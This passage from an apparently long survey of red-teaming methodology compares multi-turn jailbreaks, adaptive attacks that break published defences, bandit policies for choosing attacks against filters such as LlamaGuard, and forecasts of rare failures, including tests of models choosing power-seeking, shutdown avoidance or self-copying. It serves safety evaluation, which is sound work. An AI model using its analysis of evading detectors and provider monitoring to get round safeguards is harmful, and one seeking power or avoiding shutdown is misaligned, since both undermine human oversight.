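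*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 35% with one turn and 86% with five. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so repetition alone could explain the difference. But this assumes every request is equally difficult. If single-turn attempts always succeeded on 35% of requests and never on the rest, repetition would add nothing, and the improvement to 86% would have to come from the conversation. Running five independent single-turn attempts on the same requests would show how much of the improvement comes from repetition.

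Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, investigated the effect of the budget directly. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited all five to ten exchanges, with no restarts. They also recalculated success by requiring three judges to agree, instead of relying on each attack's own judge. These are the results for GPT-5:

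| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81% | 46% | 21% | 11% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71% | 65% | 12% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | 57% | 32% | 38% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 15% | 26% | 11% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 25% | 19% | 18% |

Chain of Attack ranks first in the first column but third in the last. Attacks that could go back, restart or switch to another plan lost the most from the smaller budget. Crescendo, which gradually steers the conversation using one fixed strategy, barely changed, and it was the best attack on the other three models under the strictest conditions.

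Zhang and colleagues also compared repeated runs of Crescendo's fixed strategy with runs that each used a different plan from X-Teaming's prepared list. Crescendo's method reached a high success rate sooner, but the final rates were similar. Random variation in an attacking model's messages can therefore provide as much variety as a prepared list of plans.

However, multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo and X-Teaming do more than repeat attempts, because they write each message in response to the target's earlier replies. Replacing Crescendo's method of writing messages with the methods used in other attacks made it much less successful. An attack that combined Crescendo's method with X-Teaming's rules for revising messages and deciding when to restart beat both originals on 19 of 21 models.

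*MultiBreak* (2026) also found that conversations exposed more failures than single prompts when each got one attempt, and that longer conversations exposed more than shorter ones. But a six-turn conversation calls the model six times, so the longer conversations also used more computation. *M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn attacks into single prompts. These often worked at least as well as the originals, so the target's replies were not always necessary. But the condensed prompts reused successful ideas from existing conversations, and an evaluator starting from nothing would have to count the work of finding those ideas.

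### Attackers who adapt to a defence

Developers often test a new defence on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that such tests provide little evidence of how well the defence would withstand an attacker who can study it and change tactics. They examined 12 published defences, most with attack success rates originally reported as near zero. Some of these defences protect against harmful requests from users, and others against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the assistant reads.

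For each defence, the researchers chose the search method they thought most likely to work. One method trained a language model to write better attacks from the scores of earlier ones. Another kept a population of attacks and repeatedly altered the best. The researchers also used gradient-based search and held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences. For example, the reported success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2% on a fixed set of prompt injections, but the population search raised it to 96%.

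Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker. The defence MELON runs an assistant twice, the second time with a different task, and checks whether it takes the same actions. An automated search given no information about MELON got past it 76% of the time. With a full description, the search succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping a defence secret from red-teamers could therefore make it look stronger than it is.

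Tests of the Circuit Breakers defence show how much a safety claim can depend on how testers search for attacks. In Beyer and colleagues' experiments, none of the five methods had a success rate above 13% against it, even with 50 answers per request. Hu and colleagues reached 83% on a Llama 3 model with the same defence, although they had used that model to select their prompts. The trained attacker in Nasr and colleagues' study succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried. These studies used different judges and budgets, so the figures don't rank the methods precisely. But a developer who had stopped after the first set of tests would have greatly overestimated the defence.

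Nasr and colleagues allowed large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their results are strong evidence against relying on a fixed list, but they don't show that optimisation beats sampling with the same computing budget. They also compared the population search with people on a selected set of cases. The human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. But hundreds of people trying different ideas amount to a very large search, so we can infer little from this about how one expert would compare with one algorithm.

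### Ordinary users and determined attackers

Repeated sampling can estimate how often ordinary users will receive a harmful answer, since different users may send the same request. The evaluator samples answers to realistic requests with the product's normal settings. The success rate of an optimised string of gibberish doesn't help with this estimate, because ordinary users would never type it.

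For a determined attacker, the number of attempts the provider can see may matter more than the amount of computation. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, point out that every call to a deployed model gives its provider another chance to notice the attack. They propose reducing the credit for each success by up to 20%, depending on how many of its allowed steps the attack used. On the Zephyr model, this lowered PAIR's score from 60% to 48%, while a method that reworded each request once stayed at 61%.

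The penalty has an odd effect, however, because it depends on the share of each attack's own allowance. An attack that uses all of its 20 steps loses more credit than one that uses 200 out of 250. Estimating the chance of detection would be more informative. If each try succeeds with probability p, and each failed try leads to a block with probability d, the chance of succeeding before being blocked is

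p/(p + (1 − p)d).

With d = 1%, an attacker who succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries has only a 9% chance of succeeding before being blocked. A prompt that works 30% of the time raises this to 98%. Detection therefore favours optimisation, provided the attacker can optimise on a private copy of the model without being detected.

Attackers often can't get such a copy, and prompts developed on one model may not work on another. When Ehghaghi and colleagues transferred GCG's prompts from one open model to another, the prompts succeeded on only 15% of requests. The prompts that Hu and colleagues selected on open models transferred much better to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An evaluator who wants to know what a determined attacker could do should include prompts developed on other models, and shouldn't assume that closed weights or a limit on repeated queries will stop the attack.

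## Experiments on choosing which known attacks to try first

Researchers have published so many attacks on language models that red-teamers can often use a library of them instead of writing new ones. Each attack is a recipe for rewriting a harmful request so that the model is more likely to comply. Trying 30 attacks on each of 100 requests would use up a team's whole budget of 3,000 attempts. If the team tries at most five attacks per request and stops when one succeeds, it needs at most 500 attempts, but it has to decide which attacks to try first. A good order has a high Success@5, which is the share of requests for which one of the first five attempts succeeds.

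### Ways to order the attacks

Two simple policies use no earlier results. An evaluator can try the attacks in random order, or take them in turn (round-robin) so that each gets the same number of tries. An evaluator with records of earlier tests can rank the attacks by past success, much as take-the-best ranks its cues. A language model can also rank them from descriptions of the attacks and the request.

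Bandit algorithms change the order of attacks as results come in. Epsilon-greedy usually picks the attack with the best record so far, but sometimes picks one at random. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each attack's success rate and picks the attack with the highest total. The bonus is larger for attacks with fewer tries.

Thompson sampling describes each attack's success rate with a Beta distribution with parameters a and b and mean a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Before each request, the algorithm draws a random value from every attack's distribution and tries the attacks in order from the highest value to the lowest.

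*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests a version in which an attack with past success rate p starts at a = 5p + 1 and b = 5(1 − p) + 1. If attack A succeeded 60% of the time in the past and attack B 40%, A starts at Beta(4, 3) and B at Beta(3, 4). The table shows what happens if A then fails on the first two requests and B is not tried.

| New results for A | Distribution for A | Mean for A | Chance that B ranks above A |
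|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(4, 3) | 57% | 28% |
| One failure | Beta(4, 4) | 50% | 38% |
| Two failures | Beta(4, 5) | 44% | 47% |

The past record counts for only five tries here, although it came from 50 requests. This lets the algorithm abandon an outdated order quickly, but random draws will often disturb a good order too.

### Results with and without a defence

The same study compared four policies for choosing from a library of 30 attacks. The first ranked the attacks by their past success rates, measured on 50 AdvBench requests without a defence. The second had GPT-4o rank them separately for each request, using those success rates and descriptions of the attacks and the target model. The third was Thompson sampling, and the fourth adjusted GPT-4o's ranking according to results on earlier requests. The study tested all four on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

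The experiments targeted three models without a defence, and one of them, GPT-5.2, with each of three defences. Backtranslation infers the user's real request from the model's answer. SmoothLLM runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results. LlamaGuard is a separate model that detects harmful requests and answers. The table shows Success@5.

| Target | Past success | Language model | Thompson sampling | Language model and feedback |
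|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% | 99% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90% | 90% | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 79% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 62% | 67% | 62.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 51% | 54% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 19% | 28% | 25.4% | 34.6% |

Without a defence, ranking attacks by past success nearly matched the most elaborate policy. The largest gap, on GPT-5.2, was about three requests in 100, which could easily be due to chance. Thompson sampling sometimes did worse than this ranking, especially on the first attempt. On Gemma, its first attempt succeeded on 50% of requests, compared with 59% for the attack with the best past record.

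The simple ranking did much worse behind LlamaGuard. It reached 19% after three attempts, and its fourth and fifth attacks added nothing. GPT-4o's ranking reached 28% even without feedback, although its prompt described the target model but not the defence. GPT-4o may have done better because it matched attacks to requests, or because it was instructed to put different kinds of attack near the top.

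The order of attacks matters more when few attempts are allowed. Against the Backtranslation defense, the first attempt succeeded on 12% of requests with the simple ranking and 39% with the most elaborate policy. After five attempts, the gap had narrowed to five percentage points.

### Why a defence changes the order

Defences can change how attacks rank because they reduce some attacks' success rates more than others. To get past a detector such as LlamaGuard, an attack must make the model comply and also avoid detection. Suppose one attack makes the model comply 60% of the time but avoids detection in only 10% of those cases, while another makes it comply 30% of the time and avoids detection in half of those cases. The first attack succeeds twice as often as the second without the detector, but with it succeeds only 6% of the time, compared with 15% for the second. Similarly, Backtranslation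 should weaken attacks that disguise a request, and SmoothLLM should weaken those that depend on exact wording.

In the experiment, the attack with the best past record fell out of the top ten with LlamaGuard in place, and the attack that had ranked seventh became the best. Past success is therefore a strong cue for choosing attacks while their ranking is stable, but a poor one when a defence changes that ranking.

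The study also measured how much the difficulty of the requests had changed, defining a request's difficulty as the share of the 30 attacks that fail on it. It compared the requests behind the past record with the test requests in two ways:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It rose from 0.08 without a defence to 0.63 with LlamaGuard. A value of 0.63 means that, at some level of difficulty, the shares of requests below that level differ by 63 percentage points.
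- The Wasserstein distance is the average distance one distribution would have to move to match the other. It rose from 0.012 to 0.083, which is equivalent to about 2.5 more of the 30 attacks failing on each request.

Both measures show that the test became harder, but they don't show whether the ranking is out of date, because they would also rise if a defence weakened every attack equally. To find that out, an evaluator has to look at individual attacks. The top-ranked attack succeeded on 36% of requests without a defence and 3% behind LlamaGuard. The chance of ten failures in ten tries is about 1% at the old rate and 74% at the new one, so ten tries are enough to reveal a drop this large. The evaluator must also try some lower-ranked attacks to see whether they now work better.

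### Starting without past results

A ranking by past success becomes a random order when there are no past results. The study repeated the tests in this situation, without a defence. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| Policy | Success@1 with past results | Success@1 without | Success@5 with past results | Success@5 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success (random order without results) | 36% | 5% | 77% | 19% |
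| Language model | 39% | 20% | 79% | 55% |
| Thompson sampling | 43% | 40% | 78% | 64% |
| Language model and feedback | 44% | 32% | 80% | 61% |

Thompson sampling had no useful order at first, but it soon learned which attacks worked and did better than even the policy that combined the language model's ranking with feedback. That policy gives the top-ranked attack 30 points, the next 29 and so on, then adds the logarithm of (1 + successes)/(1 + failures). Ten failures in a row subtract only 2.4 points, so if the other attacks have no results yet, the top attack drops no lower than third place. A bad initial ranking therefore takes a long time to correct. On DeepSeek, feedback left the language model's first-attempt success rate at 47%, while Thompson sampling reached 78%.

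The study probably shuffled the attacks once and used the same order for every request, so the 19% figure for random order on GPT-5.2 may depend partly on the luck of that shuffle. On DeepSeek, random order succeeded on 15% of requests at the first attempt and on 72% within three. If each request had its own random order, the second and third attacks would on average be no better than the first, so the success rate within three attempts should be at most about 45%.

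### The cost of the elaborate policies

GPT-4o's rankings used between 9,000 and 12,000 tokens per request. The attacks themselves used about 3,500 tokens per request on undefended GPT-5.2 with the simple ranking. Roughly 90% of the tokens GPT-4o read were identical from one request to the next, so the provider could store them and charge less.

Instead of paying for GPT-4o's ranking, an evaluator could spend the money on more attempts. When LlamaGuard protected the target model, each attempt used about 2,900 tokens, so the ranking used as many tokens as four more attempts. If stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the ranking would cost less than one attempt. The study's main results stop at five attempts, so it is unclear whether four more would have closed the gap.

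How well policies that learn from feedback perform also depends on the order of the requests. Across five orders of the same requests, Thompson sampling's Success@5 varied by 2 to 8 percentage points, and by 7 points with LlamaGuard in place. The policy combining GPT-4o with feedback varied by at most 2 points. An evaluator who uses Thompson sampling to compare two models should give both the requests in the same order, preferably repeating the comparison with several different orders.

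### A bandit with 70 attacks

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested bandit algorithms with 70 attacks and 15 open-weight models. The algorithms learned from 9,036 harmful requests, trying one attack on each, and were then tested on 1,239 new requests. With one attempt per request, Thompson sampling improved on uniform random choice by 37%, apparently in percentage points. Another bandit algorithm, EXP3, gained 27%. The advantage was smaller with several attempts per request.

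Running every attack on every training request takes more than 630,000 queries per model, 70 times as many as Thompson sampling used. An algorithm given all those results performed only slightly better than Thompson sampling. In a version of the experiment where the training and test requests came from different fields, such as finance and health care, it averaged 86.2%, compared with 84.6% for Thompson sampling.

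More complex bandits, which also used the content of each request, averaged only 47–70%. Shukla and colleagues are not sure why. These algorithms may have done worse because they had to estimate more from the same number of results.

Uniform choice is a weak baseline, however. An evaluator could spend the same 9,036 queries testing all 70 attacks on 129 requests each, and then always use the best. The researchers object that a misleading sequence of requests could make a poor attack look best. They deliberately searched for such a sequence and found one for one model, on which the chosen attack succeeded on 5% of the new requests, compared with 67% for Thompson sampling. Shuffling the requests should remove most of this problem, because with 129 requests drawn at random, each attack's measured success rate would have a standard error of at most 4.4 percentage points, and a poor attack would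 hardly ever come first.

The study also indicates which models' records are worth using. Attack choices that EXP3 learned on a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters succeeded on 87% of requests to the 27-billion-parameter version, two percentage points less than choices learned on the larger model itself. Choices learned on a small Llama model succeeded only 21% of the time on Grok, a commercial system. An attack that works well on average across many models can also do poorly on a particular one. One of the best attacks on average succeeded on just 6% of requests to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where Thompson sampling reached 49%.

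Without the training phase, the bandits did much worse. Even 1,239 requests allow only about 18 tries for each of 70 attacks. A team with a large library and few queries would therefore probably do better to use a ranking from a similar model than to learn one from scratch.

### Round-robin and adaptive planners

The *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) set five teams with automated attackers against five teams with defended coding assistants. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025), by one of the attacking teams, compared ways of choosing among the team's seven attack strategies. In each simulation, the team used the strategies in turn for 200 conversations, then let a planner choose the strategy for another 200. The table shows success rates for the second 200.

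| Planner | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

If the strategies' success rates stay the same, no planner can do better on average than always using the best strategy. So the most a planner can gain over round-robin is the difference between the best success rate and the average one. On Llama, six of the seven strategies succeeded at least 79% of the time, so there was little to gain. On Claude, one strategy succeeded about 70% of the time, while the average was 29%.

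Thompson sampling used that one strategy in 198 of its 200 conversations with Claude. Always using the strategy with the most successes in the first 200 conversations would probably have worked about as well, but the comparison did not include this much simpler rule. Thompson sampling's advantage also shrinks if those first 200 conversations count towards the budget. If 29% of them succeeded, its overall success rate was about 50%.

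The team then tried three adaptive planners for choosing among ten topics of harmful request. Success rates were 84% with round-robin and between 85% and 87.5% with the adaptive planners. With at most 200 conversations for each planner, differences this small could be due to chance.

Results from the actual tournaments are harder to interpret. The team's success rate rose from 27.8% to 34.9% when it introduced a planner, but it had also added three strategies. In the next tournament, the rate fell to 12.3% against stronger defences. *ASTRA* (2025) describes another team that replaced a bandit with a more systematic search of possible prompts. That team's success rate rose from 22% to over 90% in one case but fell by about 20% against one defender on another task. The defenders had changed too, so neither team's results isolate the effect of its method of choosing attacks.

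### Attacks that complement each other

The attacks with the highest individual success rates don't necessarily make the best set. Suppose there are ten requests. Attack A works on requests 1 to 6, B on 1 to 5, and C on 7 to 9. Ranking by past success puts A and B first, but together they work on only six requests, while A and C together work on nine.

A "greedy" rule avoids this mistake. It starts with the most successful attack, removes the requests on which that attack worked, then picks the attack that works on the most of those left. The rule needs records of which attack worked on which request, not just overall success rates. It could help in cases like the LlamaGuard test, where the fourth and fifth attacks added nothing.

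Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, apply a similar rule to attacks that search for the smallest change needed to make an image classifier mislabel a picture. At each step, their algorithm either adds a new attack or runs an existing one for longer, whichever brings the largest improvement per added query. It gave some attacks only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because further queries rarely helped.

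The resulting sets were compared with AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks, on 13 classifiers not used in the selection. Under one measure of the size of a change to the input, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under another measure, they did so on eight classifiers with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. The optimisation is done once, in advance, so later evaluators need only run a fixed list. It is uncertain whether this would work as well for language models, because their defences can change how attacks rank in effectiveness.

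### Successes and coverage

A policy that maximises successes may keep finding the same weakness. Thompson sampling succeeded 140 times against Claude with one strategy, but this gives no evidence about the other six, which it used in only two conversations in total. Each of those six had about 29 conversations in the first stage. By the rule of three, a strategy that failed in all 29 could still work about 10% of the time.

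UCB spread its conversations more widely than Thompson sampling. On Claude, it used four strategies and its success rate was five points lower. On Amazon Nova Pro, UCB used all seven strategies while Thompson sampling used three, and UCB's success rate was no lower. Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the tournaments partly for this reason.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, at the bank Capital One, measured coverage in more detail. They used collections of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics for disguising them. An attacking language model receives one request and one tactic and writes a prompt. The baseline, a method called WildTeaming, pairs them at random. The learned policy works as follows:

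1. Draw 500 random pairs.
2. Use a small neural network to predict how likely each pair is to succeed, and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Draw a value for each pair, as in Thompson sampling, and run the pair with the highest value.
4. Update the network with the result. If the attack succeeded, never use that pair again.

The researchers tested a cautious setting that explores more and an aggressive one that concentrates on what has worked. These are the results of 10,000 tries with Llama-3-70B:

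| Policy | Successes | Different requests among them | Different tactics among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 876 | 864 | 876 |
| Learned, cautious | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 |
| Learned, aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 |

The aggressive setting had about five times as many successes as random pairing but covered only 22% more requests. Its successful requests were also more alike in meaning and concentrated on medical and health topics. The cautious setting had far fewer successes but covered the most requests, on this model and on the two others tested. A developer who wants many examples for safety training might prefer the aggressive setting, but the cautious one is better for finding out how many different requests can get harmful answers.

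Simulations with learning took about as long as those with random pairing and needed one graphics processor beyond the six or nine that ran the language models. The learned policy partly transferred to another model. After training on Mistral-7B, the aggressive version succeeded on 25% of tries with Llama-3-70B, compared with 9% for random pairs and 45% after training on Llama itself.

Zymet and colleagues also report that their method succeeded on 100% and 93% of HarmBench requests for two models, compared with 98% and 67% for the best of the other methods they list. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* notes that the policy had 150 attempts per request after 10,000 training tries, and that the other methods' figures came from earlier publications. The comparison with random pairs is better evidence, because both methods had the same 10,000 tries.

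Exploration can lower the success rate of the first attempt even when it helps later. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) used bandit algorithms to choose among ten styles of attack. On GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy succeeded on 37% of requests with one attempt, compared with 30% for UCB, which explores more. With ten attempts, epsilon-greedy reached 86% and UCB 93%. Across the six models tested, epsilon-greedy was ahead on the first attempt for five. With ten attempts, UCB was ahead on three, tied on two and behind on one. Any answer without a typical refusal phrase counted as a success, so these figures probably overstate how many answers were harmful.

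Coverage is hard to measure. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes two common methods, which check how many word sequences the prompts share or how far apart their embeddings are. It points out that prompts with very different embeddings may still use the same style of attack or seek the same kind of harm. A count of the styles and harms covered is easier to interpret, though it depends on a good list of categories.

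### What success rates leave out

Stopping at the first success saves attempts but distorts the records, because the second attack is tried only on requests where the first failed. Suppose both attacks work on the same 40 of 100 requests. The records will show a 40% success rate for the first and zero for the second. If the developer then blocks the first attack, an evaluator who relies on these records will ignore the second, which works just as often. Running a few randomly chosen attacks on every request, even after another has succeeded, would give fairer success rates for the next ranking.

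A success rate also depends on who decides what counts as a success. The Nova challenge used both a program that analyses code and human annotators, according to an announcement quoted by the ACTION Institute. Against one defender, the program counted 30% of Horal and colleagues' 200 conversations as successes, while the annotators counted none. The program and the annotators may have been looking for different faults. But if a judge makes systematic mistakes, a bandit can use most of its attempts on harmless attacks, because it favours the strategies that the judge scores highly. Round-robin limits this waste because it gives every strategy an equal share of the attempts.

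## Forecasts of failures too rare to appear in a test sample

Algorithms that choose attacks by past success can't learn about a failure that never occurs during testing. Such a failure may still happen every day after release, because users send far more messages than any test includes. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since passed a billion active users.

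Suppose an assistant fails badly on one message in a million.

| Messages | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (the team's test) | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 (a large test) | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 2.5 billion (a day of ChatGPT use in 2025) | 2,500 | Practically 100% |

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. At ChatGPT's scale, that rate would mean 2.5 million failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. Forecasts based on real conversations work for more common failures, but they also have too little data for failures this rare. An evaluator can instead extrapolate from near-failures, or make failures more common in the test and correct the estimate afterwards.

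### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolate from these estimates. The probability shows how close the model came to failing, rather than only whether it failed in a single answer.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. It complied at least once with 74% of them when it sampled 10,000 answers to each.

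The forecast has five steps:

1. Draw m queries at random and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of queries score at least as high as each. For the highest of 1,000 scores, the share is about 1 in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b.
5. For n queries in deployment, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert this back to a probability with p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

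The result is the elicitation probability that one query in n should exceed, which serves as a forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. For many distributions, the largest value in a sample, once rescaled, approaches one of three families of distributions as the sample grows. In one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share above a high score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The theory doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores behave this way. Jones and colleagues assume that they do, partly by analogy with the regular improvement of language models as training grows.

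In an invented example, an evaluator tests 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Using just these two points, the scores are −2.63 and −2.22, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, so

ψ = −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41, and p = exp(−exp(1.41)) ≈ 1.7%.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
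|---|---|
| 1,000 (in the sample) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 6.5% |
| 10 million (forecast) | 16% |

Evaluators can also use the line to forecast how common dangerous queries are. In this example, about one query in 2.4 billion would cause a failure more than half the time, although this estimate extrapolates more than a millionfold beyond the sample.

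A third forecast is the chance of at least one failure across all queries, 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ). This can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a failure. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### Accuracy of the forecasts

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most of these experiments, the behaviour they tested for was writing one particular harmful sentence. An evaluator with access to the tested model's word probabilities can calculate in one pass, without sampling any answers, how likely the model is to write a given sentence.

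They compared the method with a simpler forecast that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest of 10,000–90,000 queries, from samples of 100–1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
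| Share of queries above a danger threshold, from samples of 100–1,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any failure in 10,000–500,000 queries, from samples of 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Both methods estimate two numbers, but the better one, which fits a straight line, leaves out 99% of a 1,000-query sample. The omitted queries provide little information about the tail, and fitting them well can make the fit worse in the tail. The straight line also underestimated the riskiest query less often, in 34% of cases compared with 72% for the other method.

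An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. The forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a higher figure of 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with samples of 100 queries to 1.3 with samples of 1,000.

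A harmful answer can take many forms, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in the text. The average error for the riskiest query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether that query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. But the test used 10,000 queries with at least 100 answers each, which is at least a million answers in total. A team limited to 3,000 answers could sample 100 answers for only 30 queries, and 100 answers are usually too few to distinguish an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero.

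Another test of the method covered misaligned actions and used 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job). The model answered multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. For the riskiest prompt, the method's forecast of the probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the normal distribution. A developer most needs a forecast when no prompt in the sample has pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases, the average error was 14 points for the method and 18 for the normal distribution.

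The longest extrapolation in these tests was about 900-fold, from 100 queries to 90,000. Extrapolating from 3,000 queries to a day of ChatGPT traffic would require a factor of more than 800,000.

### Many cheap queries or fewer expensive ones

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to allocate a red-teaming budget. Suppose the budget buys either 50,000 queries from a cheap model or 5,000 from an expensive one. The expensive model may write better queries, but the cheap one has more chances to write an exceptional query. The evaluator can extrapolate from a small sample of each model's queries to forecast which model would produce the riskiest one.

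The cheap model was Claude 3.5 Haiku and the expensive one was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with assumed price ratios of 10 to 100. The forecasts were right about the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

This gain is modest, and it would be smaller if the trial queries counted towards the budget. With a budget of 10,000 cheap queries and a price ratio of 10, drawing 1,000 trial queries from each model would cost more than the whole budget. The forecasts also tended to be too high, especially over longer extrapolations. This probably favoured the cheap model, because its forecasts always extended further.

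### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses the weighting already described for benchmark questions, but it can save far more tests when failures are rare. The evaluator tests inputs that are likely to cause failures more often than they occur in real use, then weights each result by the input's probability in use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose one request in 10,000 mentions a certain drug, and an assistant gets 10% of those requests wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so a test of 3,000 random requests has only a 3% chance of including a failure.

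An evaluator who suspects the drug could draw half of the 3,000 tests from requests that mention it. These requests are then 5,000 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure has a weight of 1/5,000. About 150 of the 1,500 will fail, which gives an estimated failure rate of

150 × (1/5,000)/3,000 = 1 in 100,000.

The typical error is about 8% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 16 million requests to be as precise.

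The correction requires knowing how common these requests are in real use. If one request in 1,000 mentions the drug instead of one in 10,000, the estimate will be ten times too low. The assistant may also fail on requests the evaluator didn't suspect. Suppose it fails on 1 in 100,000 of the other requests, which doubles its true failure rate to 2 in 100,000. There is a 98.5% chance that none of the 1,500 ordinary tests will reveal these failures, and the estimate will then be half the true rate. If one does appear, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 68 in 100,000. The method is still correct on average, but almost every individual estimate will be badly wrong.

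Evaluators can use an algorithm to search for the risky inputs instead of relying on a person's suspicion. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, using mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be varied to give about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were highly concentrated. On one problem, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

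Their algorithm starts with every value equally likely, notes which values appear in the failing problems, and draws those more often in the next round. It keeps some uniform sampling so that no weight becomes extremely large. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. For another model and problem, it needed about 4 to 16 times fewer, depending on how many answers the model combined by majority vote. However, the algorithm has to find some failures before it can learn from them, and the results exclude combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures.

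### ARC's comparison and later methods

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published an early comparison of such methods, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. The paper defines low-probability estimation as estimating how often a model's output has a property too rare for random sampling to detect. The experiments used very small language models with one, two or four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would output a particular token when given random strings of a certain type, such as Python code fragments. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and each method was limited to roughly the computation of 65,000 model runs.

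ARC tested two forms of importance sampling. One sampled individual input tokens more often if they made the target output more likely, and the other searched over whole strings. The main alternative, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target output. It doesn't need to find any input that causes the failure. The better of ARC's two versions splits each activation into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines parts from different inputs, so a thousand recorded activations provide a million artificial ones.

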